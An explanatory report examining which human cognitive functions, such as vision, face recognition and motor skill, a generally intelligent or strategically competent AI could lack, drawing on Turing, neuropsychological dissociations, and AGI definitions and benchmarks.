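# Which human cognitive functions a dangerous general AI would need, and which it could lack

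## Turing's argument and the terms of the question

A cognitive function is something a mind does, such as recognising a face, planning a journey or feeling afraid. A machine might do many things well, some of them dangerously well, while lacking functions that every healthy adult has. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often use the whole human mind or brain as their yardstick, asking when a machine will match a person or how much computing power it would take to equal a brain. If a machine can be dangerous without the full set of human functions, forecasters who wait for the full set will expect the danger too late, and estimates of computing power based on the whole brain may be too high. Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician whose 1936 work founded computer science, outlined this argument between 1947 and 1950.

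### A brain without a body

In 1948 Turing wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he had been designing a computer. The laboratory's director dismissed it as a "schoolboy's essay" and Turing never published it, but *The Essential Turing* (2004), edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland, reprints it. Turing proposed building a "brain" more or less without a body and listed five fields in which it might work: games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages might depend too much on the senses and on moving about to be feasible.

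The doubt is easy to understand. A machine can take in a chess position or an intercepted cipher as symbols and give the answer as symbols, but a child learning the word "kettle" usually sees a kettle and somebody pointing at it.

In a lecture of February 1947 on the computer he was designing, Turing divided the people who would work with it into masters, who would devise its programs, and servants, who would feed it punched cards, repair it and collect the data it needed. "In fact the servants will take the place of limbs," he said. He expected mechanical limbs and sense organs to replace the servants in time. He had no interest in copying the human body for its own sake, and in a talk of 1951 he compared the likely results of such attempts to artificial flowers.

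### The storage estimate

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which introduced the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing, touching or hearing them, and tries to work out which is which. Turing considered it an advantage that the game draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, so that looks and physical speed don't affect the result.

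He then asked how much storage a machine would need in order to play. His answer takes up a few sentences, and it comes apart into premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain stores between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits (bits), and the lower figures are the likelier ones.
2. Most of that storage holds visual impressions, and only a very small fraction serves "the higher types of thinking".
3. The typed game draws on the higher types of thinking and, if the opponent is blind, hardly at all on visual impressions.
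4. So a machine should need no more than 10⁹ bits to play satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man".

Turing left the third step unstated, but the remark about the blind man makes little sense without it.

A machine with 10⁹ bits would need a tenth of the brain's storage if the brain holds 10¹⁰ bits, and a millionth if it holds 10¹⁵. Turing leaned towards the low estimates of the brain, so his own figure for the saving in storage must have been nearer to ten times, though he offered 10⁹ as a ceiling and would not have been surprised by less. In his 1947 lecture he had suggested a saving of some thousands of times, for a much narrower job. He put the brain at about 10¹⁰ bits, again mostly visual, and hoped for real progress with "a few million", especially in a limited field such as chess.

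Turing's argument is poor as measurement. The range in the first premise spans a factor of 100,000. The second premise is qualified by "probably", and Turing warned his readers that he had no very convincing arguments of a positive kind. His upper estimate of 10⁹ bits, about half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, also looks low today. A language model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits at 16 bits per parameter, roughly a hundred times his estimate. This does not refute the estimate, since nobody knows how small a program could play the game well, but it does not support it either.

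The form of Turing's argument has held up better than his figures, and its most instructive part is the blind man. Turing did not explain the phrase, but the most natural reading is that the machine's human rival is blind, so the interrogator cannot expose the machine by asking what things look like. Against a sighted rival, the same machine would have to bluff when asked about sunsets or wallpaper. Whether a mind can do without visual memory therefore depends on the task.

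The argument also depends on a premise that Turing did not list, that one can remove the visual impressions without changing how the rest works. He knew that functions might depend on one another. He discussed the objection that no machine could enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought it would be idiotic to build one that did, but he conceded that this inability contributes to others, such as the difficulty of a certain kind of friendliness between human and machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* describes the typed link as a way to separate intelligence from other human faculties, and adds that Turing was sensitive to how difficult the separation is.

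Robert French turned that difficulty into an objection in 1990. People recognise a word slightly faster if they have just seen a related one, such as "butter" after "bread". French argued that an interrogator could measure these effects in a sample of people beforehand and then see which contestant matched them. He thought a machine would fail because it could acquire all the right associations only by experiencing the world as humans do. Copeland replies that the game allows only questions, so an interrogator may not bring equipment to time responses. He is right about the rules, but a better answer for this report is that passing for human is a stricter standard than being capable. A machine without human reaction times could still design a bridge or steal from a bank account. Turing himself raised the possibility that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but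 is very different from what a person does, and he called the point a very strong one.

### Helen Keller, and two senses of "needed"

Turing preferred to build a machine like a child's mind and teach it, rather than program an adult mind directly. He estimated that direct programming, at his own rate of work, would take sixty people fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. The child-machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but Turing thought neither lack mattered much. His example was Helen Keller (1880–1968), the American author who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Her case, he wrote, shows that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

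The example supports less than Turing took from it. Keller could walk, pick things up and feel their shape, so her case is evidence about learning without sight and hearing, but not about learning without legs. She had also seen and heard for nineteen months before her illness, and she had a human brain, inherited from a very long line of ancestors who could see. Her case still shows that a person can acquire language and a university education without the two senses that carry most teaching, provided that touch carries it instead.

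In 1948 Turing doubted that a machine could learn languages without sense organs and a means of moving about. By 1950 he no longer took a side. He wrote that people could start a machine on something abstract like chess, or give it the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English, and he wanted them to try both. Language models have since learned languages from text alone, with no means of moving about, although most of the people who wrote that text could see and walk.

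Keller's case concerns how a mind comes by an ability. The blind man in the imitation game concerns what a mind must have in order to use one. It is easy to slide from one to the other, because the word "needed" covers both:

- A function is **needed for performance** of a task if a system without it cannot do the task now.
- A function is **needed for development** of an ability if a system could not have acquired the ability without it, even if the system can do without it afterwards.

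A novelist who goes blind at fifty and continues to dictate novels that describe landscapes plainly doesn't need sight to do so. But she had already spent fifty years looking at landscapes, so her case can't show whether she could have learned to describe them without sight. The same limit applies to every function that an adult loses through injury or illness. Someone who loses the capacity for fear at forty and still manages money sensibly may have learned to do so by being frightened of debt at twenty.

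Evidence about development has to come from people who lacked the function from birth or early childhood, and this evidence is thinner. According to a reference entry from Lancaster University, children rarely show a striking loss of one ability with another left intact, and their impairments change with age, which makes them hard to interpret. The entry cites the psychologist Dorothy Bishop's view that researchers should study groups of children and how impairments develop together, instead of relying on single cases.

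A machine may need a function for its development or for its performance. If the function is needed only for development, the developers must provide it or a substitute during training, and can then leave it out of the finished system. If it is needed for performance, they must provide it every time the system runs.

### Leaving out and replacing

A system that lacks a human function may either omit it or substitute for it. To *omit* a function is to go without what it does. To *substitute* for it is to get the result another way, such as with a tool, a different method or a hired person. The machine in Turing's 1947 lecture had no limbs, so servants used theirs to fetch its data. Keller's education substituted touch for hearing.

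People with brain injuries often find other ways to do tasks. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies notes that a patient who has lost the normal method of doing a task may learn another, which he calls a compensatory strategy or workaround, and may even reach normal levels. So when a patient performs normally after losing a function, either the task never used that function or the patient has found a workaround. The task is possible without the function in both cases, but a workaround uses resources of its own. An estimate of the resources a machine needs will therefore be too low if it subtracts what the missing function would have used without adding what the substitute uses.

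### Functions, mechanisms and brain regions

A function is distinct from the mechanism that performs it. Turing illustrated this with the Analytical Engine, a computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed. It would have stored numbers on wheels and cards and used no electricity, yet with enough storage it could in principle have done the same calculations as an electronic computer. Turing concluded that the use of electricity is a superficial similarity between brains and modern computers, and that anyone looking for real similarities should compare their functions.

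In an animal, the mechanism also has a physical location, which matters here because some forecasters estimate the computing power that AI needs from the human brain or from evolution, an approach known as a *biological anchor*. The obvious way to lower such an estimate is to subtract the parts of the brain whose functions a machine could do without, but this works only if those parts have no other functions.

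Davies separates the localisation question, whether a function depends on one region and no other, from the dedication question, whether that region serves that function and no other. A yes to the first does not settle the second, and the psychologist Karl Lashley gave an example in 1930. Rats lost the ability to tell bright from dim only after injury to one area of the cortex, the area striata. But they lost the habit of running a maze after destruction of that area or any other of equal size. So the area striata was necessary for telling bright from dim, but it also contributed to running the maze. The effect of damage on maze running depended on the difficulty of the maze. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever the damage lay, while lesions of up to 50 per cent did not affect a simpler maze habit.

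These results are old and come from rats, but they show what would make the subtraction inaccurate. If general ability in humans resembles performance in the complex maze, then removing the visual areas also removes some general ability, and less can be left out than a map of the brain would suggest.

### What a dissociation shows

Much of the human evidence consists of *dissociations*, cases in which a person has lost one function and kept another. Suppose that a patient with damage to the temporal lobes can no longer tell objects apart by sight but can still do so by touch. Sight and touch may run on separate machinery, or they may share machinery that sight demands more of. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates the second possibility with a person who has a damaged knee and can walk normally but cannot run, because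 running demands more of the knee.

To rule out the possibility that touch is merely the easier task, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed in 1955 to look for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who shows the reverse pattern and has lost touch but kept sight. If touch were just easier, no injury should destroy it and spare sight. Teuber called such a pair of patients, known as a *double dissociation*, "conclusive proof". Davies argues that it is an inference to the best explanation, which is strong in many cases, though a better explanation could defeat it.

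Malharin and colleagues used neural networks to produce a rival explanation. They trained ten small networks to get from the spelling of 80 words to their meanings, made ten copies of each, and deleted between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. When they cut connections between spelling and meaning, most of the hundred simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to a single set of connections therefore produced a double dissociation, even though the networks had no separate part for either kind of word. But the damage made the networks worse at both kinds, so this explanation works less well for a patient who loses one ability completely and keeps the other intact.

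Whether two functions share machinery matters if the aim is to save computing power by leaving one out, but not if the aim is only to show that one is possible without the other. A single patient who has entirely lost function X and kept function Y shows that Y is possible without X, just as a person with a bad knee who can walk but not run shows that walking is possible without being able to run. But the patient doesn't show how much computing power a machine would save by lacking X, because Y may still need machinery that X uses, as walking still needs the knee.

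### Units and targets

Turing counted bits of storage and set speed aside because the parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Modern estimates mostly count operations instead. A *FLOP* (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or multiplication, and *FLOP/s* is the number of them done per second. Running a system requires a certain rate, in FLOP/s, while training it requires a total, in FLOP. A machine that works at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Turing's saving of ten to a million times does not automatically carry over to these units, because a function could fill most of a brain's memory but account for little of its activity, or the reverse. Modern estimates of the brain's computation also start from entirely different evidence.

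This report asks which human functions a machine could lack and still have general intelligence or strategic competence. *General intelligence* here means the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. *Strategic competence* means the ability to make and carry out plans that gain or keep power against opposition. A system might have much of one and little of the other, so a function that one requires may be unnecessary for the other. Some rival definitions of general intelligence require particular human functions by definition.

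## What counts as general intelligence

Whether a machine could be generally intelligent without sight, hands or feelings depends partly on what "generally intelligent" means. If a definition requires a machine to recognise images, a machine that can't do so fails it, regardless of any evidence from neurology. Some definitions are based on how many abilities a machine has from a list of human abilities, while others are based only on what it can achieve.

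Most people would say that a person born blind has general intelligence and that a chess program doesn't, but people would disagree about a language model that reads and writes only text.

### The g factor and the list of human abilities

The most widely used list of human abilities comes from intelligence testing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so people with large vocabularies are usually good at solving puzzles too. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain these correlations. The one that accounts for most of what the tests have in common is called the *g factor*, for "general".

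McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, separates two ideas that researchers often confuse. Psychometric g is a statistic that anyone can calculate from enough test results. Theoretical g is whatever mechanism in the brain produces that statistic, and nobody has identified one. The psychologist John Carroll thought that g might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently people process information, though he conceded that it might turn out to be a "mathematical artifact". His colleague John Horn thought it was only a statistical abstraction.

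The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges abilities in three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* (Kaufman, 2021) lists 17 broad abilities in the latest version, three of which, including the processing of touch, are still unconfirmed. The shared name suggests more agreement than there was. According to McGrew, who helped establish the name, it was a practical convenience for test developers, and both Horn and Carroll came to regret the impression it gave.

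CHC describes well how people differ, but for that reason it is a doubtful guide to what a mind needs. Factor analysis works on differences between people, so an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree will not show up, however vital it is. A correlation between two abilities also does not show that one depends on the other. Vocabulary and puzzle-solving may be correlated because both benefit from good health and schooling, in which case the correlation would not help us predict a machine's abilities.

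Cattell separated a few general capacities, such as reasoning and memory, from "provincial powers" that belong to particular senses or to movement. Turing drew a similar line between the higher types of thinking and visual impressions. Cattell's distinction suggests looking among the provincial powers for functions that a machine could lack, but the correlations alone can't show that a mind would work without them.

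### An examination in ten subjects

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the CHC list into a test for AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test covers ten domains worth ten points each, and an AI must score 100 per cent to count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

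| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now well out of date, but as of August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for them. Newer scores would have been useful in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts.

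The examination leaves out touch and almost all motor skill, on the grounds that it should measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The only motor skill it tests, for one point, is moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the twenty points for sight and hearing, because picking up an egg takes a good deal of mental processing, just as interpreting signals from the eyes does. The choice of abilities seems to follow the tests that psychologists already had.

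Hendrycks and colleagues cover emotion in three places rather than in a domain of its own. Understanding other people's feelings comes under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under image captioning, and working out what somebody else believes under reasoning. All three are about other people's minds, so a machine that felt nothing could get full marks.

"A Definition of AGI" uses the term "capability contortion" for a workaround that hides a weakness, such as a model looking facts up on the web because its own recall is unreliable. The paper's examination tests for the human ability itself, so getting the same result another way may not count.

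### Nine domains out of ten

Each of the ten domains is worth 10 per cent, so a system with full marks in nine and none in the tenth would score 90 per cent. A system can therefore seem close to general intelligence while lacking one ability entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90 per cent but could not store long-term memories would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

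The score of 90 per cent depends on the choice to average the results. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) lists two other ways to combine them. Taking the worst result would give the same system 0 per cent, and taking the best would give it 100 per cent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths cancel out weaknesses, and proposes a family of averages that can be made stricter. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

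Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which is stricter. Fourati replaces any score of zero with a millionth of full marks, because a zero would make the result zero or undefined when p is 0 or less, and then averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent (a point above the total in the table) to 24.

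For the system with nine perfect domains, the ordinary average is 90 per cent, the geometric mean 25, the harmonic mean practically 0, and Fourati's combined measure about 38. The geometric mean depends heavily on the number substituted for zero, which here is a millionth. With a thousandth, it would be 50 per cent.

Fourati argues for strictness because human abilities depend on one another, as when poor working memory holds back reasoning. But a machine's abilities may depend on one another differently. Fourati also points out that the best version of GPT-5 scored about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24 per cent than to 58. But the 18 and 24 per cent figures measure different things, and their closeness could easily be a coincidence.

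Neither method accounts for which domain is missing. A system that lacked only hearing, only memory storage or only the ability to reason about anything new would score 90 per cent on the ordinary average and 38 on Fourati's. Yet deafness doesn't stop an adult from running a company, whereas being unable to reason about anything new would. So 90 per cent is a fair measure of how much of the list the system covers, but a poor estimate of what it can do. How far its strengths would make up for the gap depends on the missing domain and the job.

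Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that a machine must pass their test before it becomes dangerous. They describe several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can attack power grids and financial systems.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, drew up a different list of ten at Google DeepMind. Eight are basic faculties:

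- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

The list describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system together with its built-in tools, but they admit this causes a problem, because a system that searches the web for a historical date has not shown that it remembers the date. They would therefore decide for each test which tools to allow, and give the people in the comparison group the same ones.

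They would also score each faculty separately rather than give a single overall score. Each score would be the percentage of people the system beats in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They don't count speed as a separate faculty, partly because it depends on hardware, whereas speed makes up a tenth of the marks in Hendrycks's test.

The DeepMind list treats the perception of text as separate from sight and hearing, because people take in text through their eyes, ears or fingers but a language model receives it directly. According to a footnote, a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each one is likely to help. This list does include control of a body, under generation, alongside typing and the use of tools. Social cognition covers reading faces and tones of voice, working out what others believe and feel, and social skills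 such as negotiation, persuasion and deception. As in Hendrycks's examination, the system has to recognise emotions but doesn't have to feel them.

Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. They also say that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. The two statements are compatible, because matching human generality is a higher standard than being general. But we can infer little from the second about what the weaker system could do in practice, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

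### A formula with no human functions in it

Shane Legg, one of the authors of the DeepMind list, had proposed a definition of the opposite kind nearly twenty years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula makes this precise:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

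- **π** is the agent. It can be anything that receives signals and chooses actions in response.
- **μ** is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a maze.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ. Reward stands in for achieving a goal.
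- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula includes no human cognitive functions and doesn't specify the agent's senses, limbs or internal workings. A function matters only if the agent can't earn rewards without it. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, an agent that rests at the bottom gets a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times as much as resting would on that turn. An agent that considers only its next reward never deliberately climbs, so its failure to plan lowers its score.

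The formula has serious faults as a measure. No computer can calculate K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the definition as unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The weights also favour simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

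Worse, the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the right choice of reference computer can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. For example, the shortest program on one such computer could describe a world that rewards recognising human faces, and an agent that can't recognise faces would then score close to zero. So the choice of environments can make human functions necessary for a high score. The informal definition has the same weakness, since somebody has to decide which goals and environments count.

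### Against a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that nobody can make this decision without being arbitrary. Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, but they deny that such an ability reduces to one number. To produce a number, somebody would have to divide all possible tasks into types, weight each type, and combine the results. For any scheme that does this, another that is about equally plausible gives a very different answer. For example, the system with nine perfect domains scored anything from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the rule.

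Chilson and Schwitzgebel's other objection is that the usual choice of tasks favors humans. People learn languages easily, but they have small working memories, do arithmetic slowly, and would achieve very few of their goals at the bottom of the sea. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's analogy, a person who marks down a language model for failing at human tasks is like a dolphin that blames people for being bad at echolocation.

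They call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman ability at some tasks, below-human ability at others, and mistakes that few people would make. This builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some respects and falls well short in others. She distinguishes general intelligence in a broad sense from "strict AGI", which behaves like a normal adult on ordinary mental tasks. She argues that chatbots already surpass people in so many ways that somebody would have to dumb them down to produce strict AGI. If so, AI may become superhuman without ever passing through a humanlike stage.

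The case against a single scale is weaker when abilities vary together, as they tend to in current AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found AI systems' abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. The research group Epoch AI gives each model a single capability score, which rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A single number can evidently be useful for ranking similar models, but we can't tell from it which functions a model lacks, and it may mislead when comparing minds built as differently as a person and a language model.

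### The Helen-Hawking model

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) requires an AGI to have human-level cognition, but not human-level senses or dexterity. It calls this the "Helen-Hawking model of AGI", after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed. Such an AGI needs some way to perceive and affect the world, but a screen, keyboard and mouse might be enough. It must also be able to form concepts, reason about other minds, monitor its own thinking and keep learning throughout its life.

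The two cases support slightly less than the name implies. Keller learned language through her hands, and Hawking read his computer screen with his eyes. Each relied on something the other lacked, so neither case shows that a mind could manage with both poor senses and poor movement. Hawking also fell ill as an adult, so his case is evidence about what a physicist needs to do physics, not what he needs to develop that ability.

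### The three cases

| Definition | Person born blind | Text-only model | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 85% at best | 72% at best | About 0% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Weak in one part of perception | No sight, hearing or speech, but text counts as perception | Fails almost everywhere |
| Legg and Hutter | High, if information comes in a form she can use | Depends on how it copes with new environments | Very low |
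| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | General | General to some degree, but strange | Narrow |
| Voss and Jovanović | Passes | Passes only if it keeps learning | Fails |

The definitions agree that a chess program has little general intelligence. By Legg and Hutter's measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is less intelligent than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess carries little weight in the measure because it is a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue does badly in all the others.

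The blind person is the hardest case for Hendrycks's examination. She would lose all ten points for visual processing, most of the four for visual working memory, and a few others, such as the one for the mouse pointer, so she would score about 85 per cent even if she were perfect at everything else. If a person can lose those fifteen points and still have general intelligence, then losing the same points can't show that a machine lacks it, even though Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they set a threshold for machines and were not grading people. On the DeepMind list, her result would depend on how the testers combined sight with hearing and text, which Burnell and colleagues leave open.

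A text-only model would lose the twenty points for sight and hearing and eight for working memory that involves images or sounds, so it could score at most 72. A machine could therefore win Turing's imitation game and still fall 28 points short of AGI. Legg and Hutter's formula does not deduct points for lacking sight or hearing, because its agents receive and send only symbols.

### Why keep the human list?

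Hendrycks and colleagues begin with people because humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add apes, but humans are the only example that everybody accepts. That is a reason to use the human list, because nobody has a theory of which parts of a mind matter, and anyone who leaves one out is guessing. A function that looks dispensable may support others, as the visual area of the brain helped Lashley's rats to run mazes. Tests designed for humans also have decades of results from people, while no one can calculate a score on Legg and Hutter's formula.

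The argument shows that the full set of human cognitive functions is enough for general intelligence, but not that each one is necessary. A machine that matched people on every function would be generally intelligent on any reasonable definition. However, humans are a single example with all the functions present, so we can't tell from them what would happen if one were missing.

Humans also provide more than one example of general intelligence. The list describes an adult with nothing missing, but many people with general intelligence are blind, deaf or paralysed, or can't recognise their own family by sight. Each case is evidence that general intelligence is possible without the missing function, at least in a brain that has most of the others.

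## Face recognition and whether mental functions can be removed one at a time

People with *prosopagnosia*, or face blindness, can see the eyes, nose and mouth but can't tell whose face it is, even when it belongs to someone in their own family. Face recognition looks like one of the easiest functions for a machine to do without, because it plays no obvious part in proving a theorem or planning a fraud.

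### Face blindness

Some people become face-blind after a stroke, a head injury or an infection. Others have trouble with faces all their lives without known brain damage, a condition called developmental prosopagnosia. The lifelong form is more informative about machines, because someone who was never good at recognising faces can't have depended on that ability to learn everything else.

Estimates of how common developmental face blindness is depend on the cutoff researchers use. DeGutis, Bahierathan and colleagues (2023), in *What is the prevalence of developmental prosopagnosia?*, gave 3,116 American adults a questionnaire, a test of learning new faces and a test of naming celebrities, then applied the cutoffs from earlier studies. Among cutoffs set in standard deviations, the strictest identified about 20 people (0.64 per cent) as face-blind and the loosest about 169 (5.42 per cent).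 The most common cutoff gave 0.93 per cent. The study found no natural gap between face-blind people and everyone else, but Bate, Portch and colleagues (2025), in *A taxometric analysis of developmental prosopagnosia*, used a different statistical method and concluded that face-blind people are a distinct group.

Many face-blind people keep some ability to recognise faces. The standard test of face memory has 72 questions with three choices each, so guessing gives about 24 right answers. The first seven face-blind participants listed in *Left hemisphere abnormalities in face-selective activation and functional connectivity in developmental prosopagnosia* (2025) scored between 34 and 39. So lifelong face blindness is mostly evidence about what people can do with very poor face recognition, and only occasionally about what they can do with none.

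People with congenital prosopagnosia can evidently do a great deal without normal face recognition. *Binocular rivalry reveals differential face processing in congenital prosopagnosia* (2024) reports that they often recognise people by hairstyle, posture or voice instead. One survey that DeGutis and colleagues describe found the condition in 17 of 689 German medical students (2.47 per cent), so it had not kept those students out of medical school. However, *Improving the DSM-5 approach to cognitive impairment* (2024) reports that it can harm friendships, romances and careers, and cause fear and anxiety.

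Researchers usually define developmental prosopagnosia as poor face recognition in someone with normal intelligence and eyesight, so their participants have normal intelligence and eyesight by selection. Even so, *A new approach to diagnosing and researching developmental prosopagnosia* (2022) reports that face-blind people commonly have difficulty with facial expressions, bodies, reading or objects as well. Face recognition may therefore share mechanisms with some of these abilities. But the medical students still show that a person can be very bad at recognising faces and good at learning medicine.

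### The man who could recognise only faces

A patient known as C.K. had the opposite problem. He suffered a head injury in a road accident in 1988 while studying for a postgraduate degree in history in Canada. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997), in *What is special about face recognition?*, report that he had sharp eyesight and could draw well from memory, but could no longer read normally or recognise most objects. He mistook a pen in a marble stand for a trophy until he touched it. Cafeteria food looked like coloured blobs to him. He had collected thousands of toy soldiers since childhood, but could now tell a Roman from a Greek only by touch.

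He recognised faces normally. He identified 66 famous people in one set of photographs and 53 in another, while people of similar age and education averaged 54 on each. When he was shown computer-made "children" that blended the features of two adults, he picked out the parents about as well as the comparison group did. He once recognised one of the researchers in the shower at a university gym before the researcher recognised him.

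C.K. did much worse than other people when a face was upside down or in pieces. When a picture showed a face made out of objects, he saw the face but rarely noticed the objects. Moscovitch and colleagues concluded that people normally use two systems. One, which C.K. still had, takes in an upright face as a whole. The other assembles things from their parts, and people use it for objects and for faces that the first system can't handle. A machine without the first system might therefore still recognise some faces with the second, but slowly and badly.

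Moscovitch and colleagues also cite face-blind patients who could still tell apart similar glasses, cars or sheep. These patients and C.K. form a double dissociation, which counts against the idea that faces are just harder to recognise than objects. The partial damage that Malharin and colleagues simulated does not convincingly explain this pattern either, because C.K. was no worse than other people at recognising faces.

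C.K. finished his master's degree in 1991 with the help of tape recorders and a voice-activated computer, then trained as a manager. He had lost far more of his vision than a face-blind person has, yet his language, memory and reasoning were normal. But his accident happened in his mid-twenties, after he had learned what the world looks like, so his case shows that these abilities can keep working after such a loss, not that they can develop without normal vision.

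### Modules or one way of learning

These patients show that an adult brain can lose one kind of recognition and keep the other, but not how the brain came to have separate parts.

One possibility is that evolution built mental functions separately. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on *modules*, which are fast, automatic systems that each deal with one kind of input and can't draw on the rest of what a person knows. This would explain why two lines in an optical illusion still look different in length after you have measured them and found them equal. Fodor did not think reasoning works this way, since almost anything a person knows may bear on what to believe next.

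The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went much further and applied the idea to the whole mind, which they called "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". Face recognition comes first in their list of examples, followed by foraging and choosing a mate. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues described a good candidate for such a program, the *fusiform face area*. This patch on the underside of the brain responds more to faces than to other objects. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) reports that a computer model fitted only to this area's activity identified faces better than models fitted to other visual areas.

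If Fodor's version of modularity is right, a developer could leave out the face module and keep a general ability to reason. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, there may be no such general ability, and a machine would need a separate program for each kind of problem it had to solve. The developer could still easily leave out face recognition, but a machine with only a few of these programs would not be very general.

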